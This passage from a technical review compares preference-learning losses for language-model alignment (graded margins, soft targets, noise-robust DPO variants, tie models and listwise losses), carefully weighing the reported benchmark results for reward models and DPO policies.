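Wang and colleagues conclude that the pair weight makes the best use of the grades. Its lead is 1.2 points, but starting from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings (second row) raised the score with the plain loss by just as much, from 91.5 to 92.7. The weight still added a point from that starting model, which makes the result more believable, although each figure comes from a single model with its own learning rate.

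On Unified-Feedback, the pair weight gained 0.3 points with one base model and lost 0.4 with the other, while the target margin lost about a point with both. Xie and colleagues didn't repeat the margin runs, but in their five-seed comparison of NormBT with the plain loss, the uncertainty in the average gain was about 0.6 points. If the margin runs vary as much, the weight made no detectable difference and the target margin probably did slight harm. Both kinds of margin also lowered accuracy on Chat-Hard by 2 to 4 points with both base models.

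Xie and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted to noisy grades. This is plausible, because a two-point gap in one of the merged datasets may not mean the same as a two-point gap in another. Separate ratings also miss some differences between answers. In Wang and colleagues' data, when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators who compared them directly still agreed on a winner 45.5% of the time. But noise may not be the only cause. Even with Wang and colleagues' carefully filtered grades, the target margin produced no gain when training started from scratch and a gain of only 0.3 points when it started from the helpfulness model.

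The target margin's best result is on role-play, but the test may have favoured it. Three of the test's four measures depend on the same good, normal and bad levels that supplied the grades. One of these three is how often the top-scoring answer to a question is a good one, which rose from 51.2% to 53.4% in the mixed-data run.

The amount of data may matter too. Llama 2's preference labels used a four-point scale, and according to Kim and colleagues, a margin based on that scale made the reward model more accurate on helpfulness. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 in 2024, reporting that the improvement diminished as the preference data grew. One would expect this if grades mainly make up for having too few comparisons.

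### Graded labels in DPO

Wang and colleagues also used all three losses in DPO, with the same preference pairs and the same 70-billion-parameter starting model, which makes this close to a direct test of whether a graded loss carries over. For each loss, the table shows the reward model's ranking accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with DPO.

| Loss | Reward model: RewardBench | DPO: AlpacaEval, length-controlled | DPO: Arena-Hard | DPO: MT-Bench |
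|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 40.4 | 52.8 | 8.66 |
| Target margin | 91.5 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 8.58 |
| Pair weight | 92.7 | 41.0 | 52.9 | 8.74 |
| Starting model | – | 38.1 | 55.7 | 8.22 |

Wang and colleagues describe the weighted version of DPO as the best, but the three policies are indistinguishable on AlpacaEval, where the scores have a standard error of about 1.7 points, and on Arena-Hard, where the 95% interval is nearly 3 points either way. The differences on MT-Bench are also small, and Wang and colleagues used that benchmark to choose which checkpoints to keep. The grade wasn't the only thing that changed between versions, since plain DPO ran at a beta of 0.01 and the two graded versions at 0.001.

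This is weak evidence against transfer. The policy was already instruction-tuned, and DPO of any kind did little for it (it lost about 3 points on Arena-Hard), so the grades had little room to help. The reward models and policies were also evaluated on different tests, so the weighted DPO policy might rank answers better than the plain one without writing better ones.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell proposed a version of DPO with a target margin in 2024, called DPO with an offset. The offset grows with the logarithm of the gap between the two answers' scores, so a very large gap doesn't require a very large change in the policy. They reported better results than plain DPO, especially with few preference pairs, which agrees with Meta's experience of using a margin in reward models.

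### Margins without grades

Some direct alignment methods have a target margin that says nothing about the degree of preference. The best known is SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen published in 2024. It has no reference policy, and its reward is beta times the average log-probability per token:

$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - m\right)$$

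Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and the margin $m$ is the same for every pair. Training with a fixed margin continues to separate the answers in pairs that the policy already ranks correctly, but it treats slight and strong preferences the same.

*Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) lists results for SimPO and DPO on base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In all four settings, SimPO's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate is 2.6 to 3.6 points higher than DPO's. These results don't isolate the margin's effect, because SimPO also drops the reference policy and divides by length.

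Their own method, LMPO, replaces the fixed margin with one calculated from the policy's current probabilities:

$$m = (1 - p_w)\big(1 - (p_w - p_l)^5\big)$$

where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are roughly the average per-token probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, with a correction for length. The fifth power makes the second factor almost irrelevant. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, their difference to the fifth power is 0.00001, and even a difference of 0.5 gives only 0.03. The margin is therefore close to $1 - p_w$, which is large when the policy finds the chosen answer unlikely, however good or bad the rejected one is.

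LMPO's length-controlled win rate was 3.2 points above SimPO's with the base version of Mistral and within 0.3 points of it in the other three settings. Its AlpacaEval answers were 12% to 25% shorter in three of the four settings. Its main benefit is therefore shorter answers, and these results are not evidence about graded preferences.

### Soft targets in both settings

Kim and colleagues provide the fullest comparison here, because they apply the same graded loss to reward models and to DPO and score both on the same benchmark. They fine-tuned Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on ordinary dialogues, then used these to train reward models and DPO policies on about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 had rated every answer from 1 to 10, and the difference between the two ratings in a pair served as the grade.

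The table gives their results on RewardBench, with the change in the average and in three categories. The DPO rows show scores for the implicit reward.

| Model | Plain | Soft target | Change | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 2B | 63.6 | 65.7 | +2.1 | −0.2 | +4.5 | +4.5 |
| DPO, 2B | 59.4 | 62.3 | +2.9 | −0.5 | +0.4 | +10.2 |
| Reward model, 7B | 73.3 | 74.6 | +1.3 | +5.3 | +3.4 | −6.1 |
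| DPO, 7B | 73.0 | 75.6 | +2.6 | +3.0 | −2.6 | +6.0 |

In average scores, the improvement carries over to DPO, which gains slightly more than the reward model at both sizes. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy also improved, from 71.8 to 72.7.

The results by category match less well than the averages. With the 7B models, the soft target lowered the reward model's reasoning score by 6 points and raised DPO's by 6, while on safety it raised the reward model's score and lowered DPO's. If both models had learned the same thing about preferences from the loss, we would expect them to improve on the same kinds of question. The figures have no error bars, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They are still a reason to treat the matching averages as some evidence, but not proof, that the same mechanism was at work in both settings.

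The best value of $\gamma$ didn't carry over from reward models to policies either. Kim and colleagues used 0.5 for the reward models in their best-of-n test, but 2.2 for the 2B policy and 1.1 for the 7B one. For a pair whose ratings differ by one point, these values give soft targets of 62%, 90% and 75%. A developer who tuned the loss on a reward model and copied that value into DPO would have trained towards quite different preferences.

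Kim and colleagues measured policy quality with MT-Bench. They also trained policies on 55,000 pairs of Reddit answers from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), using the difference in net votes as the grade.

| Starting model and data | Before | DPO | DPO with soft target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
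| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | – | 7.41 | 7.58 |
| Gemma 2B, SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B, SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

The UltraFeedback gains on MT-Bench are too small to mean much. One of Kim and colleagues' control runs indicates how noisy the scores are. They removed the 6% of pairs in which both answers had the same rating, which should hardly matter, and plain DPO's score fell by 0.47 points, from 7.40 to 6.93. The soft target had added only 0.13 points. They also chose the checkpoints with the highest MT-Bench scores, so the benchmark was not an independent test.

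The gains on Reddit votes are much larger, and plain DPO made the 7B model worse. Vote gaps are also the most informative grades for judging whether to trust a label. Kim and colleagues sampled evenly across vote gaps, so a quarter of the pairs differed by two votes or fewer, while another quarter differed by 27 to 43,000. In one pair, the chosen answer had 142 votes and the rejected one 140. The DPO policy's implicit rewards corresponded to 96% confidence in the chosen answer, compared with 69% for the soft-target policy. Earlier work with this dataset had usually kept only pairs with large gaps, and plain DPO would probably have looked better with that selection.

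A soft target could also help because it stops rewards from growing without limit, whatever the grades are. To check this, Kim and colleagues gave every UltraFeedback pair the same softened target, and the 7B policy scored 7.12, below plain DPO. This suggests that the grades themselves matter, though the same caution about noise applies.

Both settings provide better evidence that the soft target limits overtraining. During a third pass over UltraFeedback, plain DPO's implicit reward differences on held-out pairs rose sharply and its MT-Bench score fell. With the soft target, the differences stayed moderate and the score rose. In the best-of-n test, answers chosen by the plain reward models stopped improving at 64 samples, and with the 2B model they were slightly worse at 256. Answers chosen by the soft-target reward models kept improving. A finite optimum for the reward difference would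 produce both results.

All of these methods require grades, which many preference datasets lack. Kim and colleagues suggest estimating them from how similar the two answers are, since more similar pairs in UltraFeedback tend to have smaller rating gaps. The relationship is loose, and it would be misleading in code and mathematics. If two programs differ only by a bug, a similarity-based grade would set the target near 50% and the pair would have almost no effect on training, whereas NormBT gives such pairs more weight.

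## Noisy labels and ties

Some labels in every preference dataset are wrong, because annotators misread answers, get tired or click the wrong button. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of the pairs in modern preference datasets are corrupted or inconsistent.

In the one experiment below that tests both settings, noisy labels hurt DPO less than they hurt training with a separate reward model, although one would expect the reverse. A reward model learns from all the labels before the policy changes, so correct labels on similar pairs can outweigh a wrong one, and a developer can check the model's ranking accuracy before using it. Even if the reward model memorises a wrong label, it scores wrongly two particular answers that the policy may never write. In DPO, each wrong label directly makes the worse answer more likely and the better one less likely. Correct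 labels can outweigh it here too, but DPO carries less of what it learns from one wording to another.

### Label smoothing and robust DPO

Suppose annotators reverse a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels at random. Label smoothing gives every pair the same soft target, a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ that the labelled answer is better. If $d$ is the reward difference, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{smooth}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(d) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-d) = -\log\sigma(d) + \varepsilon d$$

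With implicit rewards this becomes conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead of adding it, and rescale the result:

$$L_{\mathrm{robust}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(d) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-d)}{1-2\varepsilon} = -\log\sigma(d) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,d$$

They call the DPO version robust DPO. Both losses depend only on the reward difference, so the same formulas work for reward models.

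At a flip rate of 10%, the smoothed loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = 0.9$, or $d = \log 9 \approx 2.2$. In DPO with a beta of 0.1, the log-ratios of the two answers then differ by about 22. The plain loss has no finite optimum for a pair with one label, and the robust loss falls towards minus infinity as $d$ grows. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two rewards apart. A negative number means the loss pulls them together.

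| Reward difference | Plain | Smoothed | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.11 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.14 |

The two remedies have opposite effects on the learned reward difference because they address different problems. Smoothing stops the model from becoming too sure of any single label, while the robust loss corrects for the way random errors shrink reward differences. Suppose the true reward difference is 1, so people prefer the better answer 73% of the time. With 10% of labels reversed, only 68% favour it. Given many labels, the plain loss yields a difference of 0.78, the smoothed loss 0.61 and the robust loss 1.00. The robust loss recovers the true value because, averaged over the random flips, it equals the plain loss on clean labels.

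However, all three losses rank the answers in the same order. With plenty of labels, random flips therefore don't reduce ranking accuracy, and a developer could offset most of the shrinkage by lowering beta. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) confirms this with a simulation that fitted a linear model, in effect a tiny explicit reward model, to preferences with 10% to 40% of the labels reversed. The robust loss reduced the average error in the learned weights from 0.632 to 0.406, but the angle between the learned and true weights, which determines the ranking, was 0.383 with both losses.

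The robust loss also did not improve the angle when the errors depended on a feature of the answers (0.592, compared with 0.591 for the plain loss). Adjusting for an overall flip rate can't correct a systematic mistake, such as favouring longer answers. Mistakes of that kind need other remedies, such as data augmentation.

When labels are few, even random noise is a problem. For a simplified class of policies, Chowdhury and colleagues' error bound implies that robust DPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate $\varepsilon$ of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

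### Smoothing and correction in practice

Xie and colleagues used label smoothing as a baseline for NormBT, the method that rescales each pair's update to a reward model. Smoothing lowered average accuracy on RewardBench from 72.25% to 69.95% with Gemma 2B and from 75.24% to 74.39% with Llama 3.2 3B. The first drop is large compared with the variation between their repeated runs, but the second could be due to chance. They attribute the drops to smoothing further weakening the already weak updates on pairs of similar answers. This explanation fits the Gemma model's results, in which the reasoning score fell by 3 points, but the Llama model's reasoning score rose slightly while its safety score fell.

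Xie and colleagues added no wrong labels, so their result shows the harm smoothing does on ordinary data. Smoothing can help a reward model when the data contains deliberate errors. To test this, Chowdhury and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels on 10,000 training pairs for the film-review task used in the original DPO experiments. They then trained GPT-2-large either with DPO or with PPO against a reward model. The table gives the sentiment classifier's average score for the final reviews, where 1 is best.

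| | Clean labels | Noisy, plain loss | Noisy, smoothed | Noisy, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The robust loss helped in both settings, while smoothing helped only the reward model. At a flip rate of 40%, smoothing sets a target of 0.4 for the reward difference. In DPO this limits how far the policy can move, whereas PPO can keep following a reward model's ranking even when the scores are close. That may explain the different results, but the evidence is weak. Plain DPO's score swung between 0.72 and 0.93 during training, and Chowdhury and colleagues report no repeated runs. The task is also unusually simple, since the policy only has to sound positive.

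The same result does suggest that a reward model gives little protection against random errors, because they reduced PPO's performance more than DPO's. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) also trained reward models with the smoothed loss. Chowdhury and colleagues report that the resulting policies were better than the ordinary pipeline's when the data were noisy.

Smoothing has done worse in DPO. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and reversed up to 30% of the labels. They supplied conservative and robust DPO with the true flip rate. The table shows how often a reward model rated each policy's answers above those of plain DPO trained on unaltered labels, averaged over three seeds.

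| Labels reversed | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | Reliability-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | – | – | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% | 55.1% |

Compared with standard DPO, robust DPO consistently recovers some of the performance lost to noisy labels, while conservative DPO consistently loses more. Chowdhury and colleagues found the same ranking on a dialogue dataset, using Llama 2 7B and an assumed label flip rate of 10%. Robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, standard DPO by 46% and conservative DPO by 39%.

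The low beta of 0.01 in Luo and colleagues' runs may have put smoothing at a disadvantage. As with target margins, a small beta puts the optimum out of reach (a log-ratio difference of 220 at a flip rate of 10%), so smoothing only weakens the gradient. At a flip rate of 30% and a reward difference of zero, the gradient with respect to the reward difference has a magnitude of 0.2 for the smoothed loss, 0.5 for the plain loss and 1.25 for the robust loss. Some of the gap between the methods could therefore come from the size of their gradients, although an optimiser that adjusts its own step size would reduce this effect.

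### Estimating which labels are wrong

A single flip rate treats a careful judgement and an accidental click alike. RE-PO, Cao and colleagues' method, instead estimates how likely each label is to be correct. It starts from an assumed reliability $\eta$ for each annotator, such as 0.9. If the policy's implicit rewards give the labelled answer a probability $p = \sigma(d)$ of being better, the confidence in the label is

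$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

The policy trains with $w$ as its soft target, and the annotator's estimated reliability moves towards the average confidence in their labels. Both estimates change during training.

At a reliability of 0.9 and a reward difference of zero, $w$ is 0.9 and the push towards the labelled ranking is the same as with 10% smoothing. At a reward difference of −4, meaning that the policy ranks the pair against the label, $w$ drops to 0.14 and the push is only 0.12, compared with 0.88 for smoothing. At a difference of 4, the push is 0.02, as in plain DPO. RE-PO therefore has no finite optimum, and its effect comes from largely ignoring labels that disagree with the policy's ranking.

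In Cao and colleagues' formula, $w$ is always higher than $p$ as long as the assumed reliability is above 50%, so the update still favours the labelled answer, if only weakly. This contradicts their statement that a very low confidence reverses the direction of training.

They added RE-PO to four direct alignment methods: DPO, SimPO, IPO (which uses a squared loss) and contrastive preference optimisation (which adds a separate loss to make the chosen answer more likely). The starting models generated the training answers, and they treated all the labels as coming from one annotator. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates and the change in points from smoothing or RE-PO.

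| Method | Mistral 7B, plain | Smoothing | RE-PO | Llama 3 8B, plain | Smoothing | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | +1.2 | +7.0 | 40.8% | +0.5 | +3.3 |
| IPO | 30.8% | −1.1 | +2.1 | 43.6% | −3.3 | +4.7 |
| SimPO | 28.3% | −1.8 | +2.1 | 44.5% | +3.6 | +2.4 |
| Contrastive | 26.3% | +2.2 | +1.3 | 35.9% | −0.6 | +4.2 |

Smoothing helped in four cases and hurt in four, with an average change of about zero. RE-PO helped in all eight, by 3.4 points on average. Robust DPO scored 28.1% and 37.3% with the two models, below plain DPO both times, so its success with artificially flipped labels did not extend to these ordinary ones.

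The largest gain, 7 points for DPO with Mistral, is probably too high, because Cao and colleagues appear to have picked the best of eight RE-PO settings on the same benchmark. The other seven averaged 31.3%, a gain of 2.8 points. The gains for the other three methods are also hard to attribute to the reliability estimates, because RE-PO first converts every loss into a probability, which changes the loss. IPO's squared loss, for instance, becomes logistic. DPO is the only method for which the comparison isolates the effect of the reliability estimates.

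On MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 people, RE-PO gave each annotator a separate reliability and raised DPO's win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% with Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% with Llama. This is better evidence than a test with randomly flipped labels, since real disagreement is less regular. But the method assumes that every pair has one true preference, so someone with unusual but consistent tastes looks as unreliable as someone who isn't paying attention.

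Luo and colleagues' reliability-weighted DPO gives each pair its own weight $w$ and models the probability of the observed label as $w\,p + (1-w)(1-p)$. A weight of 1 means the label is fully trusted, 0.5 means it carries no information, and 0 means it is reversed. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 unless the policy clearly contradicts the label.

Any such method is limited in what it can detect. If the true reward difference is 2, even someone who knew the true rewards and thought a flip as likely as not would be wrong 12% of the time about whether the label was reversed. Luo and colleagues prove that finding every reversed label among $n$ pairs requires reward differences of the order of $\log n$. For their 20,000 pairs that is about 10, a difference at which people would almost never disagree.

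In the Qwen 2.5 experiment, reliability weighting flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with about 12% of the correct ones. When 30% of labels were reversed, roughly a quarter of the pairs left at full weight therefore still had wrong labels. Yet the weighted policy won 55.1% of comparisons, while plain DPO won only 41.7% with 20% of its labels wrong, so removing wrong labels can't explain most of the difference.

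It also beat plain DPO when no labels were reversed. UltraFeedback may already contain enough labelling mistakes to explain this, or pairs that contradict the policy may do harm even when their labels are right. Cao and colleagues mention related work that removes pairs that are too difficult for the model, whatever their labels. PLC-DPO, another recent method that adjusts each pair separately, did equally well while spreading its corrections evenly over correct and reversed labels. Both methods improved the policy's answers but slightly lowered ranking accuracy on clean pairs.

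Reliability weights use only reward differences, so they could be used unchanged to train a reward model. Luo and colleagues mention a method, R3M, that adds a correction to each pair's reward difference and extends to DPO. Neither they nor Cao and colleagues trained a language model as an explicit reward model with their weights, so these gains are evidence only about direct alignment.

### Ties

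Sometimes two answers are equally good, and a label that names a winner is little better than a coin toss. Two old extensions of the Bradley-Terry model allow for a third outcome. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper assumed in 1967 that judges can't perceive a difference smaller than some threshold $\alpha$:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(d-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - \sigma(d-\alpha) - \sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

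Roger Davidson's version of 1970 makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two answers' chances of winning:

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}+2\nu e^{-d/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu e^{-d/2}\,P(\text{win})$$

With $\alpha = \log 3$ and $\nu = 1$, two equally good answers tie half the time in both models. The table shows the chances that the first answer wins, ties or loses.

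| Reward difference | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 2 | 71%, 25%, 4% | 53%, 39%, 7% |
| 4 | 95%, 5%, 1% | 78%, 21%, 1% |

Both models carry over directly to DPO. For a clear win, the Rao-Kupper loss is the ordinary loss with a target margin of $\alpha$. For a tie, both losses are lowest when the two rewards are equal. In DPO all implicit rewards start at zero, so a tied pair's loss is already at its minimum before training begins. The pair affects the policy only once training on other pairs makes its two rewards differ.

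Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested these losses on translation and summarisation. For translation, they sampled 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to plain DPO's training data, with the slightly better version as the winner, made the policy worse. With either tie model, the policy did about as well as one trained with plain DPO on the clear pairs alone, and it stayed closer to the reference policy.

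Modelling ties also improved the implicit rewards. On held-out tied translations, plain DPO trained on clear pairs gave reward differences with a standard deviation of 13, so it often strongly favoured one of two equally good translations. The Rao-Kupper version reduced the standard deviation to 1.3. It also correctly classified pairs as clear or tied 73% of the time, compared with 60% for plain DPO. But neither change produced better translations than discarding the ties.

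For reward models, the evidence on ties is mostly theoretical. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) considers annotators who must name a winner and choose at random when they see no difference. Plain Bradley-Terry training then underestimates reward differences. With the threshold used above, it learns a true difference of 1 as 0.77, almost the same shrinkage as with 10% random flips. The order of the answers again stays the same.

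In their only test with explicit reward models, Liu and colleagues used a small network and randomly generated rewards. A model trained on labelled ties estimated reward differences more accurately than a plain one, by 0.02 to 0.04 on average. They did not report ranking accuracy or the quality of any policy for these models. All their language-model experiments use DPO.

One of those experiments applies a correction to data without tie labels, but in the wrong direction. It enlarges the reward difference inside the loss, so the model fits the labels with an even smaller difference. A true difference of 1 would be learned as 0.58. The correction multiplies reward differences near zero by 1.8, which resembles using a larger beta. This may be why a 160-million-parameter DPO model ranked test pairs more accurately with it (60.4%, up from 53.3%). All the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/240,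 which suggests a small test set.

In another experiment, language models labelled some pairs as ties. The tie-aware policy's advantage over plain DPO grew with the share of ties in the training data and was clearest when every pair was a tie. But ties alone don't push a tie-aware policy away from its starting point, so the all-ties result mainly shows that no training is better than training on arbitrary labels. Liu and colleagues didn't compare tie-aware training with discarding the ties.

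Neither group trained a language-model reward model on ties alongside a DPO policy. The main benefit Chen and colleagues found was that the policy stayed closer to its reference, which would matter little for a reward model. A reward model might still use ties to learn which differences between answers people don't care about.

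## Other ranking objectives: hinge, squared, listwise and pointwise losses

The Bradley-Terry loss uses the logistic function to turn a reward difference into a penalty. Researchers have created several direct alignment methods by replacing the logistic function in DPO with another function. Others have changed how the policy scores an answer, trained on ranked lists instead of pairs, or judged each answer on its own. Most of the differences in performance disappear when every method is tuned equally carefully, although the papers that propose these methods usually report better results than DPO.

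### Replacing the logistic function

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, cover the pairwise losses with one formula:

$$L = f(d), \qquad d = \beta\rho_w - \beta\rho_l$$

As before, $\rho$ is the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy, so $d$ is the implicit reward difference. If $d is an explicit reward difference instead, the same $f$ gives a loss for a reward model. $f$ must slope downwards at zero so that training begins by raising the chosen answer's reward relative to the rejected one's.

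A squared function gives identity preference optimisation (IPO), and a hinge gives sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). The exponential and Savage losses come from older work on classifiers and had no direct counterpart among alignment methods when Tang and colleagues wrote. In the table, "push" is how strongly a training step raises $d$. The last two columns give the $d$ at which each loss is lowest when there are many labels and 73% or 99% of them favour the same answer.

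| Loss | $f(d)$ | Push at $d=-4$ | Push at $d=0$ | Push at $d=2$ | Learned $d$, 73% | Learned $d$, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | $\log(1+e^{-d})$ | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Squared (IPO) | $(d-1)^2$ | 10 | 2 | −2 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | $\max(0,\,1-d)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential | $e^{-d}$ | 54.6 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 2.3 |
| Savage | $1/(1+e^{d})^2$ | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 1.0 | 4.6 |

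With one label per pair, the logistic loss keeps increasing the difference between the two rewards without limit, while the hinge loss stops at a difference of 1 and the squared loss shrinks larger differences. The drawback of the hinge loss is that it learns the same difference whether a narrow majority or nearly all of the labels favour one response. The Savage loss gives almost no weight to pairs that the model ranks badly wrong, much as RE-PO does with labels it estimates to be unreliable, whereas the exponential loss gives such pairs the most weight.

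*Cal-DPO* (2024) mentions that IPO and SLiC may have an advantage because they don't assume Bradley-Terry preferences. Tang and colleagues show that under the squared loss, the reward the model learns for an answer reflects, up to a constant, that answer's average chance of beating the other answers in the data. This average exists even when preferences are circular.

A loss with a finite optimum also doesn't replace the KL penalty. It limits the log-ratios of answers in the dataset, whereas the penalty in reinforcement learning covers every answer the policy generates. Tang and colleagues found that the two kinds of regularisation generally differ, and that policies trained with different functions reached similar quality on summarisation once each function had its own beta. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025) tuned DPO and IPO separately and got a better AlpacaEval result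 from DPO. These results give little sign that any one function is reliably better for policies.

### Replacing the score

Other methods keep the logistic function and change what goes into it. SimPO uses the average log-probability per token, with no reference policy. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which Hong, Lee and Thorne published in 2024, uses the log of the odds:

$$s(x,y) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

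Here $p$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. ORPO also adds an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer, because it was meant to replace both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Zhao and colleagues show that, for pairs the policy already ranks correctly, ORPO's preference term behaves much like SimPO's without the margin and with a beta of $1/(1-p_l)$, where $p_l$ is the value of $p$ for the rejected answer. Beta is therefore 2 when $p_l$ is 0.5 and 5 when it is 0.8.

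The link to reinforcement learning is weaker for these scores. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) derives a simplified SimPO from an objective that rewards variety in the policy's answers instead of closeness to a reference policy. The prompt constant cancels as in DPO, but the derivation leaves out SimPO's margin and its division by length. Dividing by length would turn the constant into $\beta\log Z(x)/|y|$, which would not cancel between answers of different lengths.

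Dividing by length has a practical benefit. When Zhao and colleagues added it to DPO, the policy's answers became shorter at every beta they tried. Adding a fixed target margin only lowered DPO's win rate. None of these scores can improve an explicit reward model, which doesn't compute its reward from the probability of writing the answer, so a success for SimPO or ORPO is evidence only about policies.

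### The loss for a ranked list

When annotators rank several answers to one prompt, a developer can split the ranking into pairs or use it whole. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to whole rankings, treats a ranking as a series of choices. A person picks the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. For $K$ answers numbered from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

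$$P(y_1 \succ \cdots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. With two answers, it is the Bradley-Terry loss. Replacing each $r_k$ with $\beta\rho_k + \beta\log Z(x)$ gives the DPO version. The factor $Z(x)^\beta$ then appears in the numerator of each fraction and in every term of its denominator, so it cancels, as *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) also notes. This leaves the same formula with implicit rewards. Rafailov and colleagues included this version in the original DPO paper but ran no experiments with it.

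Suppose annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the policy's implicit rewards for them are 0.4, −0.1 and 0.2, so it wrongly ranks C above B. In the table, a positive push means that a training step raises the answer's reward.

| Answer | Implicit reward | Chance of being picked first | Chance of being picked second, after A | Push, Plackett-Luce | Push, three separate pairs |
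|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 41.2% | – | +0.59 | +0.83 |
| B | −0.1 | 25.0% | 42.6% | +0.32 | +0.20 |
| C | 0.2 | 33.8% | 57.4% | −0.91 | −1.02 |

The probability of the correct ranking is 0.412 × 0.426 = 0.175, and the loss is 1.74. Before training, all six orders were equally likely and the loss was 1.79.

The Plackett-Luce and pairwise losses both correct the mistake, but they differ in how hard they push each answer up or down, and the difference grows with the length of the list. With eight answers at the start of training, the Plackett-Luce loss pushes the worst answer down almost twice as hard as it pushes the best one up, and it raises the top five. The pairwise loss pushes the best and worst answers equally hard and raises only the top four. This hardly matters in a reward model, where only the order and spacing of the scores count. But a policy becomes more likely to write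 any answer the loss raises, including the fifth-best of eight.

The model also handles incomplete rankings. If annotators say only that A is best, the first fraction is enough. *STAIF* (2026) uses this to train on one preferred answer against several others. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) generalises the idea to any partial order by summing the probabilities of all complete rankings that agree with it.

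### What lists did for reward models and for policies

For reward models, the clearest benefit of lists came from how the pairs were grouped. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model overfitted after a single pass when they shuffled all the pairs, because each answer appeared in up to eight separate updates. When they put all the pairs from one ranking into the same batch, still using the Bradley-Terry loss, accuracy on held-out pairs improved. This also took less computation, since the model read each answer once instead of once for every pair.

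The Plackett-Luce loss also has a theoretical advantage. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved in 2023 that, when rewards are linear in known features, fitting whole rankings makes better use of plentiful data than splitting the rankings into pairs. In November 2023, Zhu and other researchers at Berkeley released Starling, a chat model whose reward model was trained with this loss on lists of seven answers ranked by GPT-4. Reinforcement learning against that reward model raised the policy's MT-Bench score from 7.81 to 8.09. The data were also new, so the loss may account for little of the gain.

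In 2023, Song and colleagues applied much the same loss to policies in a method called preference ranking optimisation (PRO). They reported that longer lists gave better policies, but their longer lists included answers from stronger models such as ChatGPT, and the policy could also have learned by imitating those answers.

In February 2024, Liu, Qin and colleagues published a more controlled comparison, *LiPO*. They sampled eight answers per prompt from a 770-million-parameter T5 model, had an 11-billion-parameter model compare every pair, and used each answer's average chance of winning as its label. They trained the same policy with pointwise, pairwise and listwise losses. Training on all the pairs in a list worked better than sampling a single pair, so this benefit of lists carries over from reward models to DPO. The Plackett-Luce loss gave no further gain over pairwise DPO on the same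 lists.

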